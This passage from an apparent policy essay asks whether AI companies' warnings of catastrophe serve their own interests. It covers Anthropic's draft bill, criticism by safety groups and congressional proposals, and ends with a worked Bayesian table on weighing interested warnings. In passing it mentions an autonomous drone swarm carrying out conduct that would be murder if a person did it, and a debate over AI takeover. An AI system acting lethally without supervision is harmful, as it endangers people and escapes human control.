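That list is shorter than California's. It leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as unsupervised conduct that would be murder if a person did it, the clause that would most clearly cover Lanier's swarm. A company might well prefer a short list because it wants rules that are convenient for itself, or because it wants to get a bill through a divided Congress.

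Other facts fit the charge less well. The framework that Anthropic published in June, which the company says the draft bill represents, would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). It would therefore cover Anthropic but exempt small newcomers. Amodei also announced in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay therefore did little for safety, but losing six weeks is a real disadvantage for a company competing with other developers.

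Some of the groups most worried about AI catastrophe now publicly criticise AI companies, which is evidence against the claim that fear of AI mainly serves those companies. The two sides were sometimes allies in 2023, when executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. But in November 2026 the centre released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and by its own count more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The organisers accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of dropping an earlier commitment to pause. Two months earlier, the centre's political arm and the Future of Life Institute had joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that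 protect public safety".

The letter also suggests how an alliance can set priorities unintentionally. The groups' three demands all concern advanced AI models: binding standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. At the end of the letter, the groups mention protection for children who use chatbots as one of several other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". A consumer group that signs therefore gains allies but gives its own subject less prominence.

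In Congress, the companies haven't got all they wanted. Anthropic's draft would override stronger state laws, but none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would. Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, was glad that the companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), and then proposed a licensing system. If the companies raised the alarm to get gentle rules, they may be failing.

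Even proof that the companies had the worst motives for their warnings would not show that the danger is imaginary. Suppose an observer thinks a danger is 20% likely to be real, and a company would warn of it with 90% probability if it were. How much the warning should change the observer's estimate depends on how likely the company would be to give the same warning if the danger were not real.

| Chance that the company would warn if there were no danger | Observer's estimate after the warning |
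|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the company's motive is so strong that it would warn whether or not the danger was real, so the observer should ignore the warning and keep the estimate at 20%. To lower it, the observer would need evidence about AI systems, such as tests, incidents or an argument that the feared behaviour can't occur.

The same applies to people with a motive to play the danger down. Lanier works for Microsoft, which sells AI, and this may have given him a reason to call takeover a myth. Even if it did, his argument about the drones would be no better or worse for it.
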